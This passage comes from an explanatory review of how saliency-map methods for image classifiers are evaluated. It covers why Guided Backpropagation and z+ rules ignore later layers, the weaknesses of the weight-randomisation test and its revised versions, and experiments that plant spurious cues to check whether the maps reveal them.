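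With the two-pixel patch (1, 0), for example, a filter's result is just its first weight. Of the eight filters (±1, ±1) and (±2, ±1), only (1, 1), (1, −1), (2, 1) and (2, −1) give a positive result and pass the ReLU. Their average is (1.5, 0), which is the patch multiplied by 1.5. The average resembles the patch because the ReLU lets through only the filters that happen to match it, even though none were designed to recognise it.

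Overlapping patches then add up to nearly the whole image. The match is inexact because the averaging returns faint patches as strongly as bright ones. Nie and colleagues handle this by assuming that all patches have similar strength.

The same calculation applies to the ordinary gradient of the sum-pooling network, where every V is +1. With many random filters instead of one, that gradient would also reproduce the image.

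Small filters make the recovery practical. For filters of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of a thousand are enough to keep the error of the average below 0.1. In their experiment, a random network with 256 filters of 7 × 7 pixels gave a recognisable picture of a tabby cat. A network without convolution, in which each of 4,096 hidden units received the entire image, gave only noise. The average of its random weights has to approximate about 150,000 numbers at once, compared with 147 for a 7 × 7 filter. A network without convolution still gave a worse picture with 70,000 hidden units and a much smaller image than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

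More layers make little difference as long as the weights are random. Nie and colleagues show that the signals reaching the first layer of a deep random network still behave approximately like random numbers centred on zero, so the same argument applies. In a random VGG16, Guided Backpropagation reproduced fine details of the photograph.

The theorem assumes random weights, so trained networks need a separate argument. Many trained first-layer filters respond to edges, so patches without an edge tend to activate none of them and disappear from the map. Later convolutional layers remove more patches, including much of the background. Nie and colleagues call the result partial image recovery. The trained weights determine which patches remain, but which ones remain hardly depends on the class.

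Nie and colleagues support that last claim by comparing the incoming weights of two units in VGG16's first fully connected layer. They infer that both units send nearly the same picture back because the two sets of weights have nearly the same distribution. This inference is the weakest step in the argument, because two units can have the same distribution of weights with the large ones in different places.

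Their experiments are more convincing. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, changing the class the map was supposed to explain altered gradient maps far more than Guided Backpropagation maps. In another test, a tiny perturbation to a photograph of a panda made the network classify it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed drastically, but the Guided Backpropagation map barely changed.

They also randomised parts of the trained VGG16. Randomising only the fully connected layers left the Guided Backpropagation map looking the same. Randomising only the first convolutional layer blurred it, so the method does react to early weights. This conflicts with the original report that the maps stay the same no matter how much of the network is randomised. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) traced the conflict to a bug in the 2018 code that kept the maps of both guided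 methods identical when early layers were randomised. The bug may also affect the comparison of bone X-ray maps, which involved a completely random network. The finding that the maps stay the same when later layers are randomised still stands, since Sixt and colleagues reproduced it.

### Backward rules that forget the class

Guided Backpropagation is one of several methods that replace the derivative with their own rule for passing scores backwards. Sixt and colleagues tested a wide range of them and found that most ignore the later layers. Their mathematical explanation applies most directly to the z⁺ rule, used in Excitation Backpropagation, Deep Taylor Decomposition and one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation.

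The z⁺ rule divides a unit's score among the units below it in proportion to their positive contributions, and ignores the negative ones. If three lower units contribute +6, +2 and −5, they receive shares of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. For a whole layer, the shares form a matrix Z without negative entries. The map is a product of such matrices:

map = Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ × v

Here v marks the class the user asks about, and Zₙ belongs to the last layer. The map can explain the answer only if changing v or Zₙ visibly changes the map after all the other multiplications.

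With non-negative matrices the difference fades. Suppose each layer has two units and that every layer's matrix has the columns (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7). Starting from v = (1, 0) for "cat" and v = (0, 1) for "dog", the maps are:

| Layers | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.7) |
| 2 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.45, 0.55) |
| 4 | (0.625, 0.375) | (0.5625, 0.4375) |
| 8 | (0.602, 0.398) | (0.598, 0.402) |

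Each layer halves the gap between the two maps, and both approach (0.6, 0.4). Multiplying by a non-negative matrix mixes its columns, and the result lies between those columns. The next multiplication mixes these mixtures, so the range of possible maps keeps shrinking. With negative entries, a layer could subtract one column from another and produce a map outside that range.

In the limit, all columns of the product are multiples of a single column c. The product is then a rank-one matrix, cγᵀ, where γ lists the multiples. Multiplying it by v gives (γ · v) × c. The choice of class and the last layers affect only the number γ · v. Rescaling the map for display removes the number's size and leaves at most its sign, so randomising the last layer can swap the red and blue areas but can't move them.

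Sixt and colleagues proved that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges in this way if the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. In a simulation with layer sizes like those of VGG16, random non-negative matrices had converged to within the computer's rounding error after seven multiplications. Convolution slows convergence because each filter mixes only neighbouring positions. The maps can then lose information about the class at each location before they lose it across the whole image.

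Sixt and colleagues measured convergence in real networks by replacing the scores at a late layer with two different sets of random numbers, propagating both back to the image and comparing the directions of the results. On VGG16 and ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, nearly all the modified rules reached an alignment of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. One variant of layer-wise relevance propagation that weights negative contributions heavily converged less on VGG16, but its maps were noisy. The rules that converged also gave almost identical maps for the correct class and a randomly chosen one.

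DeepLIFT was the exception and did not converge. It compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference image, and it lets positive and negative scores influence each other as it passes them back. When Sixt and colleagues separated the positive and negative scores, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods, as the theory predicted. The variant of layer-wise relevance propagation that is equivalent to gradient times input also fails to converge, because its matrices contain negative entries.

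The theorem does not cover every method that failed. Guided Backpropagation applies a ReLU to the signals themselves, so its backward pass is not a simple product of matrices, and Sixt and colleagues refer to Nie's analysis for it. For PatternAttribution, which tries to separate signal from noise in each layer's input, they have measurements but no proof. Zimmermann and Loho attributed SplitLRP's insensitivity to the top of VGG16 to the growing size of the numbers. The theorem suggests another reason, since it concerns long chains of layers without negative weights, like the one in SplitLRP.

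The problem is easy to overlook because most ImageNet photographs contain one main object, and a map of that object looks right for any class. When Sixt and colleagues used a photograph with a Persian cat and a spaniel, the z⁺ maps for the two classes were nearly the same. They allow that this similarity may matter less in some applications, such as brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, where local low-level features may be sufficient because the disease affects the whole brain and the scan contains little evidence against it.

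*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) objects that the existing theories describe known behaviour without predicting anything new. This is unfair to the matrix theorem, given the DeepLIFT experiment. The paper proposes that these maps show which input information a network uses and should not be read as scores for pixels. It also notes that they have helped to find spurious correlations. Even if both points are right, a map that is the same for "cat" and "dog" cannot explain why the network chose "cat".

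### Gradients that change while the answers stay the same

The plain gradient avoids these failures and passes the weight randomisation test. But the gradient of a logit can reflect properties of the weights that have no effect on the network's answers.

A classifier turns its logits S₁, S₂, … into probabilities with the softmax function:

probability of class i = exp(Sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ)

Suppose we add the same function g(x) to every logit, where g can be any function of the image. This multiplies the softmax numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(g), so the factor cancels. No probability changes for any image, but the gradient of each logit changes from ∇Sᵢ to ∇Sᵢ + ∇g. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that the gradient of a single logit can be given almost any structure without affecting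 the classifier.

The two-pixel classifier can serve as an example once it has a second class. Let the logits be 3a − 2b and a + b, and let g = −3a + 10b:

| | Original network | After adding g |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of class 1 | 3a − 2b | 8b |
| Logit of class 2 | a + b | −2a + 11b |
| Gradient of class 1 | (3, −2) | (0, 8) |
| Difference between the logits | 2a − 3b | 2a − 3b |
| Probability of class 1 at (0.5, 1) | 0.12 | 0.12 |

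Both networks give the same probabilities for every possible image, but pixel a is the more important one for class 1 in the first gradient map and has no importance in the second.

Grad-CAM also starts from the derivative of a logit, so it has the same weakness. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with an altered VGG-19 and a photograph of a football. The altered network's Grad-CAM map was stuck on the upper left corner of the picture when computed from the logits, but was the same as before the alteration when computed from the probabilities.

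Using probabilities or the training loss therefore removes the effect of g, but it creates other problems. Srinivas and Fleuret note that when a network is very confident, the loss and its gradient are both close to zero, so small disturbances can dominate the map. They also show that a tiny, rapid ripple in the loss can cause a large change in its gradient. For example, adding ε sin(mx) changes the loss by at most ε, but it can change the derivative by up to m × ε, where m can be arbitrarily large.

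This shows what is possible but doesn't establish what usually happens. People don't add an arbitrary g to a network by accident, and the gradients of ordinary trained networks do have visible structure. But the training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for every g. The gradient's structure must therefore come partly from something other than the loss, such as the architecture or the way training proceeds.

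Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits may double as a rough model of what images of each class look like. Their gradient would then point towards a more typical image of the class, not necessarily towards what separates that class from the others. They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by training some networks to model the images better and one to model them worse. As a check, they generated pictures from each network by increasing the logit for a chosen class, then ran an independent classifier on them. It recognised the intended class in 59 per cent of the ordinary network's pictures, 73 per cent after training to improve the image model and 16 per cent after training to damage it.

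The gradient maps followed the same order. Maps from the improved networks were clearer and better identified pixels that could be replaced without harming accuracy. They even identified such pixels for the ordinary network better than its own gradients did. A map computed from one network can thus predict another network's behaviour fairly well.

The experiments show that a better image model improves the maps, but not that ordinary gradients look structured for this reason. The ordinary network was a poor model of images, since it assigned a higher density to noisy pictures than to real ones. A network trained to keep its gradients small did better than the one trained explicitly to model the images, with 80 per cent of its generated pictures recognised, so smoothness may explain part of the improvement. Srinivas and Fleuret do not explain why an ordinary network would model its images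 at all.

They advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients for interpretation where possible, but this advice is broader than the algebra supports. A user who wants to know why the network answered "cat" rather than "dog" can take the gradient of the difference between those two logits, where g cancels exactly. In the two-pixel example, this gradient is (2, −3) for both networks.

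## Is the randomisation test fair?

The randomisation test is only partly fair. Its critics all accept that a map should depend on the learned weights, but they doubt that the similarity of two maps measures this dependence well, because several other things also affect the similarity.

### Signs and black pixels

The dispute began with an early version of the test. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reported that networks with random weights gave explanations visually and quantitatively similar to those of trained networks. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note about*, defending Integrated Gradients, a method they had helped to invent.

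Sundararajan and Taly blamed two choices in the analysis. The comparison ignored the signs of the scores, and it included the black pixels, which make up nearly 80 per cent of a typical MNIST image and score zero in every map. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation between trained and randomised maps fell to 0. When they used absolute values but left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was randomised, then levelled off at about 0.4.

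The remaining 0.4 has little to do with what the network learned. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by pixel brightness, so the brightest pixels of a pen stroke tend to get the largest scores whatever the weights are. Sundararajan and Taly multiplied images of digits by random vectors and found an average correlation of 0.424 between the products. For an absolute-value comparison of this method, the correlation that random gradients would produce on the same images is therefore a fairer baseline than zero.

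The signed maps changed as well. Whole strokes of a digit stood out in the trained network's maps, while the coloured areas in the randomised network's maps looked disjointed. Parts of an 8 flipped from positive to negative. The sum of the scores also shrank towards zero, which the usual rescaled display hides.

This defence covers only the scores, not the picture that a user sees. Even a signed display helps users less than the correlations suggest, because they normally have no randomised map to compare with their own. Sundararajan and Taly concede that people look at the visualisations rather than the numbers. They also say they have not shown that any of these methods is trustworthy, only that the experiment did not show them to be untrustworthy.

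Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, removed the multiplication by the input from Integrated Gradients. On an Inception network, this roughly halved the SSIM between trained and randomised maps, and the maps looked random from the third randomised layer on. They recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplier. Without it, though, the scores no longer sum to the change in the output.

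### From photographs to text

Kokhlikyan and colleagues also ran the test on BERT, a language model they had trained further to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. BERT represents each token (a word or part of a word) by a long list of numbers called an embedding. Integrated Gradients gives each number a score, and the researchers added up these scores to get one per token. After randomisation, the typical similarity to the original token scores was close to zero, with or without the multiplier.

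They attribute this to cancellation in the sum. For example, if a token has the embedding (1, 3, −3) and its gradients in two unrelated networks are (2, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1), multiplying the embedding by each gradient element by element gives the scores (2, −3, −3) and (−1, 3, 3). In both lists the last two scores are the largest in size, as they are in the embedding. Summing each list gives −4 and 5, which no longer show this shared pattern.

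The contrast between images and text is less sharp than Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest, because they used different measures for the two. They used SSIM for images and, for text, cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of scores. When they computed rank correlations for both, the typical values were close to zero, so some of the difference comes from the measure. The rest is real, since a sentence has no outline that multiplying by the input could copy into the map. A poor result for Integrated Gradients on photographs is not a reason to expect one on text.

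### One object in the picture

An MNIST image contains only a digit. If a random network responds to the digit at all, a faithful saliency map of that network highlights the digit, and so does a faithful map of a trained network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the two maps can then look alike even when the saliency method works correctly. ImageNet photographs with one centred object may cause the same problem.

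They formalise this with a causal graph, in which the task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers test it on. To separate the effect of training from the effect of the task, they add up the differences over several tasks t:

effect for image x = Σ [map(x, network trained on t) − map(x, random network)] × P(t | x)

Yona and Greenfeld use more formalism than their argument needs. The original test already compares both networks on the same image, and holding the image fixed blocks the unwanted path in their graph. Their point is only that the effect of training on a map varies from task to task, so a test on a single task cannot show that a method ignores the weights.

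Their experiments use tasks in which the right map should differ from a random network's map:

- They deleted the bottom half of about half the MNIST digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. On an ordinary whole digit, its Guided Backpropagation map differed clearly from that of a random network.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another learned to name the digit, both with 99 per cent accuracy. Each network's maps highlighted the object it had to name.
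- They placed two small ImageNet photographs next to each other, for example an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from a group of five classes that included espresso, never from the group that included baboon. A ResNet18 reached about 77 per cent accuracy on this task. Its maps highlighted only the espresso, while those of a random network highlighted both pictures.

The gradient map and Guided Backpropagation both passed, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in the test to prefer either. They judged the results from example maps and reported no similarity scores. A visible difference refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation never responds to the weights, but it does not measure how often the method highlights the right object.

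Yona and Greenfeld's comparison also doesn't rule out the more specific criticism that Guided Backpropagation ignores the later layers, because they compared trained networks with completely random ones and did not randomise the top layers alone. A network that never has to classify baboons can discard baboon features in its early layers, and Guided Backpropagation does respond to early weights. The method may therefore be able to show which features a network always ignores, but not why the network gave one answer rather than another.

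### Occlusion tests rank the methods differently

An occlusion test hides the parts of an image that a map scores highest and measures how far the network's confidence in its answer falls. If those parts mattered to the answer, the confidence should fall quickly. The randomisation test instead keeps the image the same and changes the trained network.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, ran an occlusion test and the randomisation test on three ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0) with 1,000 images. For the occlusion test, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image, one after another, with patches from a blurred copy. Guided Backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly beat the gradient map, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in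 this test, but did worse than the gradient-based methods in the randomisation test.

At least one of the two tests must be a poor guide to faithfulness, and occlusion has its own problems. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the altered images are partly implausible and that hiding regions in a different way would give different results. The test may also favour any method that outlines the main object, because blurring the bird in a bird photograph is likely to lower a classifier's confidence however it identified the bird. The comparison did not include an edge detector, which could have shown how much of Guided Backpropagation's success depends on the network. The gradient map measures sensitivity to tiny changes, so removing whole patches does not test what the map was designed to measure.

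Binder and colleagues offer two explanations for the conflict. One is about how the randomisation test measures similarity, and the other is about what randomisation does to a network.

### Noise gets the best score

For two patches A and B at the same place in two maps, SSIM is the product of two fractions:

SSIM = (2 × meanA × meanB + C₁) / (meanA² + meanB² + C₁) × (2 × cov + C₂) / (varA + varB + C₂)

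Here var is the variance of the scores within a patch, and cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two patches tend to have high scores in the same places. C₁ and C₂ are small constants. The first fraction is at most 1. If the covariance is not negative, the second fraction is smallest when the covariance is zero, which gives the bound:

lowest SSIM ≤ C₂ / (varA + varB + C₂)

With C₂ = 0.0009, a common value for maps scaled from 0 to 1, and a variance of 0.05 in each patch, the bound is 0.0009 / 0.1009, or about 0.009. Two patches of unrelated random numbers have an expected covariance of zero, so they reach this almost perfect result without containing any information about the network. If another method's maps keep some structure after randomisation, with a covariance of 0.02 and equal means, the SSIM is 0.0409 / 0.1009, or about 0.41. The test therefore gives the noise a better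 result than this method, even if the method is faithful and the shared structure is really there in both networks.

Binder and colleagues prove the same for rank correlation, again assuming non-negative covariances. Replacing similarity with squared distance does not help, because noise then gets the largest distance. After they rescaled the maps to a common strength, unrelated maps with means near zero had an expected squared distance of 2. The gradient map and Integrated Gradients came close to that value.

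They suspect noise, since gradients in deep ReLU networks fluctuate almost like random numbers. The value of 2 is compatible with this but doesn't prove it, because a noise-free map that changed completely would also give 2. The theorem shows that the similarity score cannot distinguish the two cases, so a lower similarity is not evidence of a better method. In the peer-reviewed version of *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) also warn that tuning a method's settings to do well on this test may select the noisiest settings.

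### Trained layers that stay in place

Noise explains how a bad method can pass. To explain how a good method could fail, Binder and colleagues examine what remains of a network when only its upper layers are random. They write the network as two parts:

f(x) = g(φ(x))

The lower part φ keeps its trained weights, and the upper part g gets random ones. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, f can't respond to it either, whatever weights g has. A faithful map gives that pixel a score near zero before and after randomisation, and every such pixel makes the two maps more alike.

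They illustrate this with VGG16, replacing all the weights above layer 12 with five different sets of random weights. In a photograph of a tench, the LRP maps highlighted the outline of the fish and features of a face and hat both before and after randomisation. The surface of the lake stayed irrelevant throughout. It was already unimportant at layer 12, and all the weights below that layer were still trained.

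Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose a unit with random weights receives two groups of inputs, equal in number, and every input in the first group is at least ten times as strong as any in the second. When the first group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the second group's total exceeds it is at most:

½ − arctan(10) / π ≈ 0.03

If the weak group has nine times as many inputs, the limit rises to about 0.09. So the parts of the image that activate the trained lower layers most strongly will probably dominate a random upper layer too. The proof covers a single unit, and the evidence for whole networks comes from experiments.

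ResNets preserve even more, because their skip connections add a layer's input to its output, and randomising the layer leaves that added input unchanged. The network behaves approximately like a sum, A(x) + B(x), in which only A changes. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single convolutional layer of ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits before and after were still clearly correlated, and an LRP map barely changed. A map that changed completely would have misrepresented the new network.

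This is a good objection to randomising one layer at a time, but it is weaker once the top classifier layer is random, because no skip connection goes around that layer. A faithful map may still highlight the junco then, since a random mixture of the features below still depends on the bird. But the signs of the contributions should become arbitrary, and Binder and colleagues agree that the test is most misleading when it ignores signs. Preserved lower layers can explain why some outline remains in a map, but they hardly explain why SplitLRP's signed ranking of the pixels was almost identical after the top three layers of VGG16 became random.

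Binder and colleagues suggest measuring change only at pixels that the lower layers respond to, and leaving out whatever passes through skip connections. They admit that these refinements are hard to define and may work for only one architecture, while the original test works for any network. Gupta and Arora had already asked for less disruptive checks, because randomising a layer and training on corrupted data both alter a network drastically.

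### Two repaired tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two new versions of the test in response to the criticisms in Binder's paper. Two members of the team worked on both papers.

To remove noise, the smooth model parameter randomisation test (Smooth MPRT) averages each network's maps over 50 noisy copies of an image, as SmoothGrad does, and then compares the two averages. It also randomises layers from the bottom up, so that trained lower layers never pass their features to random upper ones.

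The team tested seven methods on VGG16 and ResNet-18. Smoothing raised the similarity considerably for gradient-based methods and hardly affected Guided Backpropagation or LRP with the z⁺ rule. This supports the claim that noise had made gradient-based methods look better on the test. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank by only about a tenth, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise that averaging can remove therefore explains little of the gap.

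Smoothing also changes what the test examines, because a smoothed test of the gradient method is largely a test of SmoothGrad. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing blurs the distinction between such methods, and that noise is arguably part of a method and should be kept in the evaluation.

Bottom-up randomisation has a similar drawback. It destroys the early features first, which changes the maps that most methods produce, so it is a poor way to find out whether Guided Backpropagation ignores the upper layers. Hedström and colleagues themselves say that this order needs more empirical study.

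Efficient MPRT abandons the comparison of two pictures. It sorts a map's scores into bins and measures how evenly they are spread, using the entropy:

ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. The result of the test is the relative rise in entropy when the whole network becomes random:

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

For example, suppose a trained network's map has six of its eight pixels in one bin and two in another. Its entropy (base 2) is 0.81. If the random network's map has two pixels in each of four bins, its entropy is 2, and the score is (2 − 0.81) / 0.81, or about 1.47. The reasoning is that a random network's answers are less certain, so a faithful explanation of them should be less orderly. Pure noise is equally disorderly for both networks and should score about zero, which deals with the main weakness of SSIM.

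But the entropy doesn't measure where the scores are. If the highlighted area moves from the bird to the sky and keeps its shape, the test detects no change. A method can also score well because its map becomes more varied for the wrong reason. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient map and SmoothGrad on this test, the reverse of the original ranking. This may be because it recovers nearly the whole photograph from a random network but only parts of it from a trained one. A whole photograph usually contains a wider range of values, so the entropy would rise even though the map had become less informative. Hedström and colleagues did not examine this possibility.

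They compared ten methods and a purely random map on four combinations of network and dataset. No method was best on all four. The random map scored lower than on the original test, as it should, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and one variant of LRP scored slightly below it. The rankings differed strongly from those of the original test.

To check the tests themselves, the team measured whether their results stayed stable under slight disturbances and changed under severe ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect reliability, they obtained values for 16 combinations of classifier, dataset and group of methods:

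| Test | Lowest value | Highest value | Combinations where it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Smooth MPRT | 0.53 | 0.69 | 7 |
| Efficient MPRT | 0.55 | 0.74 | 9 |

One of the two new versions ranked first in all 16 combinations, but this overstates their advantage, because the original had to beat both to rank first. The original beat one of them in 8 combinations, and many of the differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Hedström and colleagues describe their versions as more reliable, which is true on average, but none of the tests scores close to 1.

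### What a result can establish

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the randomisation test as a necessary condition for any explanation method. This use is largely unaffected by the criticisms, provided the condition is specific enough. Hedström and colleagues found that every method they tested changed at least slightly when the weights were randomised, so all of them pass if any change counts. The test becomes informative when it targets a particular part of the network. If a map for "junco" and its signs stay almost the same when only the classifier layer is randomised, the map cannot show how the network weighed its features in favour of that answer. It might still help show which parts of the photograph the lower layers respond to.

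The test is harder to justify as a way to rank methods. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists, scores each method by averaging the correlation between its original and randomised maps over all layers. Binder's theorem applies directly to this score, because adding noise can improve it. Binder and colleagues conclude that the similarity should only be used to establish whether randomisation affects the explanation, not to choose between two methods that both pass.

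Researchers have not settled on a replacement. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses the original procedure with absolute rank correlations. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, uses Efficient MPRT and a test that compares a network's maps for two different classes. The second test does not change the weights and checks directly for maps that don't depend on the class, but it too relies on SSIM, so random noise would score well on it.

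Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and sorted their measures into 41 groups. They note that when a heatmap looks wrong, a viewer cannot tell whether the model or the explanation is at fault. The randomisation test can sometimes settle this by showing that the explanation method ignores the relevant weights. If the method passes, the viewer still cannot tell which is at fault.

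## Do the maps reveal what a model relies on when the answer is known?

Saliency maps sometimes reveal what a model relies on, mainly when it is a visible cue that the user already suspects. Passing a randomisation test doesn't show that a method can do even this, because noise generated from the model's weights also passes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper about methods that find plausible explanations in untrained networks, calls ruling out such explanations "a low bar".

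A stricter test needs a network for which the experimenters know what features it uses. As *AttributionLab* (2023) points out, a network may use different features than a person would, so a map that highlights the object a person would look at can seem right but be wrong. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared maps for 11 image classifiers with masks that mark a pet or a diseased area of lung. The maps for larger models mostly matched the masks no better than those for smaller models, and some models classified well although almost nothing in their maps fell inside the mask. Comparing maps with masks cannot show whether the networks used other parts of the image or the maps were wrong.

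To test saliency maps against a known answer, researchers add a spurious cue to the training images of one class, check that the network has learned to use it, and see whether the maps highlight the cue.

### Planted backgrounds and wrong labels

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a convolutional network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network was still 97 per cent accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animal in them, so it had learned to use the backgrounds.

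The researchers used SSIM to compare the maps of 15 methods with two versions of the right answer. The first was a flat mask that gives all the relevance to the background and none to the animal. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, and two scored below 0.08. For the second version, the researchers weighted the mask by each method's own map of the empty background, and all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. They conclude that the maps identify the planted background.

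The second comparison is lenient. An edge detector would probably score well too, because it draws the same bamboo with or without a dog in front of it. The first comparison has a different weakness. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a model on the same data and found that it was highly accurate on the backgrounds alone, but also on the animals alone. A correct map may therefore give the animal some of the relevance.

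The 2020 study also tested other faults. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10 per cent of the training labels and compared the maps of a mislabelled image with those from a network that had learned from the correct label. The maps were similar, with an SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99, so they would hardly help anyone find the wrong labels. The similarity may be partly due to the network, which was 93.2 per cent accurate on its training images and may not have learned many of the flipped labels. If so, the maps should look alike. The team also re-initialised VGG-16 from the top layer down and confirmed that the maps from Guided Backpropagation and several related methods do not depend on the upper layers.

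They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The median ratings were:

| Model | Gradient map | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
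| Planted backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most participants noticed that the maps for the model with planted backgrounds did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended the model. Participants rejected the model with wrong labels mainly because its predictions were wrong. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps probably did make participants suspicious of the backgrounds, since the median rating fell by two points. However, every participant saw a map, so there are no ratings based on predictions alone for comparison.

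### A cue that nobody suspects

An engineer who inspects a new model usually doesn't know what might be wrong with it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) designed the experiments in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* around this situation. They trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50 on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. One class in the training data carried a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

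To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes, and measured how often it switched to the cue's class. They called a network spurious if this happened more than 85 per cent of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10 per cent of the time for every cue and class. They then compared maps from the two kinds of network. These are the average SSIM values for the hand X-rays and the tag:

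| Maps compared | Gradient map | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on tagged images, with a mask of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged images, with a mask of the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious model with normal model, on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps highlight the tag when a model relies on it and the image contains it. Guided Backpropagation does this best, even though it failed the randomisation test.

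The second row shows false alarms, in which the normal model's maps resemble the mask of the tag although the model ignores the tag. For the gradient map on dog photographs, the normal model's similarity to the mask was higher than the spurious model's, at 0.76 against 0.71. A highlighted tag was therefore not enough to conclude that the model relied on it. SSIM may exaggerate the problem, because the mask is blank nearly everywhere and any map with large blank areas will partly match it.

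The third row represents a user who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown cue. Their evidence is less clear, because by their own rule of thumb an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, so three of the methods gave noticeably different maps for the two models. But a user normally has only one model, so cannot make this comparison, and two normal models might differ just as much. A more basic problem is that even a perfectly faithful map of an untagged X-ray has no tag to highlight.

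None of the four methods revealed that a model relied on blurred backgrounds, even when the researchers knew about the blur. Cues in real data can be just as diffuse. Adebayo and colleagues mention a hip-fracture detection network that relied on the type of scanner, which does not necessarily leave a mark in any one part of the image.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common scale for different kinds of explanation and argues, more hopefully, that some may be effective for unknown cues. However, a measurable difference between explanations does not show that a user could name the cue by looking at one model's maps.

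The 2022 experiments also covered two alternatives to saliency maps. One of these, TCAV, estimates how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, with few false alarms, but it missed the blur. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, they could not tell the spurious models from the normal ones.

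Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on the model's answer for a test image. When the test image had a known cue, more of the top-ranked training images carried that cue for the spurious model than for the other model. This was true of all three cues, including the blur. But these training images also belong to the class that the model predicts, so the ranking can make a faulty model look consistent to someone who doesn't know about the cue. When the test images lacked the cue, influence functions did not separate the two models either.

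Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated models on the same five-point scale. This time a control group saw only predictions, and the researchers warned some participants about possible spurious cues. With or without a warning, the median rating for the spurious model was 4 in the control group and 3 with SmoothGrad or influence functions. With TCAV, it was 3 without a warning and 2 with one. SmoothGrad maps therefore made people a little more cautious, but only the warned TCAV users rejected the model.

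### Forcing the network to use the cue

A network trained on images with a planted cue may still use the rest of the image. To prevent this, Zhou and colleagues made the rest of the image useless for predicting the label. They collected 1,200 photographs of each of several bird species, paired species that are easy to confuse, and assigned the two labels within each pair at random, so the birds carried no information about the label. They then altered every image with the positive label by adding a watermark or noise, blurring it, or changing its brightness or hue. A network that ignores the alteration can only guess, with an expected accuracy of 50 per cent.

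Of 100 ResNet-34 networks trained in this way, 70 were more than 95 per cent accurate, so they must have relied almost entirely on the alteration. A map should then give nearly all of its scores to the altered region:

share = Σ |score| inside the region / Σ |score| over the whole image

They counted the same region in unaltered images, because a network can reach the answer "negative" by finding no watermark there.

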